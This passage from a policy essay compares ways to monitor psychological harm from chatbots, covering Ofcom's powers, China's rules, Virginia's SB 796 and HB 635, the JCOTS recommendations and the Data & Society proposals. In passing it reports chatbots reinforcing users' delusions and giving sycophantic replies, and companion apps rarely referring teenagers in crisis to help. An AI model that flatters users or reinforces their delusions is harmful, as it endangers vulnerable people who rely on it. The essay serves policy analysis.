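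Companies do not have to report psychological harms to Ofcom as they occur, and the Yellow Card scheme covers only chatbots that count as medical devices. Ofcom has two powers that would suit a monitor. It can make a company that the act covers pay for a report by an independent expert whom Ofcom chooses or approves. After a child dies, it can also obtain data for the coroner about the child's use of a service. Ofcom has to ask a court to block a service.

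China regulates emotional dependence directly. A draft rule from December 2025 would have required companies to bring in a human when a user threatened suicide, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A service with a million registered users would have had to send regulators a security assessment, including how long people used it and what they complained about. The final rule took effect in July 2026, the same month ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pulled their companion apps.

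Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a chatbot without waiting for a court, so they can act faster than any American agency. But information about the chatbots goes to the government, and no independent body can check whether a suspension was justified. With so little scrutiny, a monitor that powerful could easily do more harm than the chatbots.

### Two proposals for incident reports

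SB 796, a bill in Virginia's Senate, closely resembled the rules for medicines. It would have given companies 15 days to tell the Attorney General about any death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency they knew was linked to their chatbot. It would have applied to companies with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, with fines of up to $50,000 per day of violation. A House bill, HB 635, would have made companies publish an anonymised catalogue of incidents. The legislature passed neither bill in 2026 and sent both to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study.

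JCOTS recommended in August that Virginia try again. Companies would report adverse incidents to the state's health and behavioural health departments, and send the behavioural health department a yearly report on users' complaints. Community services boards, the local agencies that run public mental health care, would also give that department data on mental health crises linked to digital products.

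The last of these proposals is the most promising. One agency would receive reports from both the companies and the people treating patients, so it might notice a rise in admissions that a company had missed. It would still need user numbers and a way to check which patients had used which chatbot. JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law. An independent monitor could supply that expertise under contract.

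*Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) sets out recommendations from Data & Society, a research institute that has interviewed chatbot users and clinicians. Companies would report high-risk events in a standard form, including conversations in which a chatbot reinforced a delusion. They would also report how often their software detected a crisis, how often it was wrong, and how long it took to connect a user with human help. They would document changes to their models, and independent researchers would have a clear way to study the chatbots.

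The error rates and the dates of model changes would make these figures much easier to interpret than California's count of referrals. Oduro also wants protection for users of all ages. Most of the people the institute interviewed already knew they were talking to a machine, so she doubts the reminders in many state laws will achieve much.

### The case against new mandates

The evidence that chatbots cause psychological harm is still weak, and a legislature could easily ban the wrong feature. JCOTS agrees that there is little evidence of a causal link across the whole population. It recommends legislation anyway, because some individuals have suffered extreme harm and because waiting for better evidence did not work with social media, where companies kept much of the relevant data to themselves.

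That is a better argument for reporting duties than for rules on design, because a mistaken reporting duty would do less harm. Requiring companies to report deaths would waste some staff time if the chatbots turned out to be harmless. But if a state forced companies to make their chatbots colder and this turned out to be a mistake, some lonely people would lose something that helped them.

Cost is a more practical objection. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed Adam's Law, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company with five employees can't readily pay for an audit, and if only large companies can afford to follow the law, it may protect them from competition. California responded by exempting companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from the audits until 2032.

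That exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, which may need audits more than large companies' chatbots do. JCOTS cites a 2025 study in which researchers tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers in a health crisis. General assistants referred them to a specific source of help 73 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for companion apps. Virginia's threshold of 500,000 monthly users would be better, since an app can have many vulnerable users but little revenue. Even small companies could reasonably be required to report deaths, since reporting costs much less than commissioning an audit.

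Companies also complain that they could face 50 different sets of rules. The problem is real, since legislators in 34 states proposed about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, but states can reduce it without waiting for Congress. Adam's Law accepts an audit done for another law if its scope is similar. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's draft regulations would accept largely the same methods of estimating age as California's. States could also agree on one incident form, which would let a monitor combine their data. A single federal duty to report would be simpler still, but a federal law that blocked the states' rules without creating such a duty would leave everyone with less information.

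The US Constitution may limit which questions the form can include. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it probably violated their right to free speech. A requirement to report deaths and hospital admissions should be easier to defend, since these are facts. A requirement to report every "sycophantic" reply would be riskier, because the company would first have to give its opinion on what counts as flattery.
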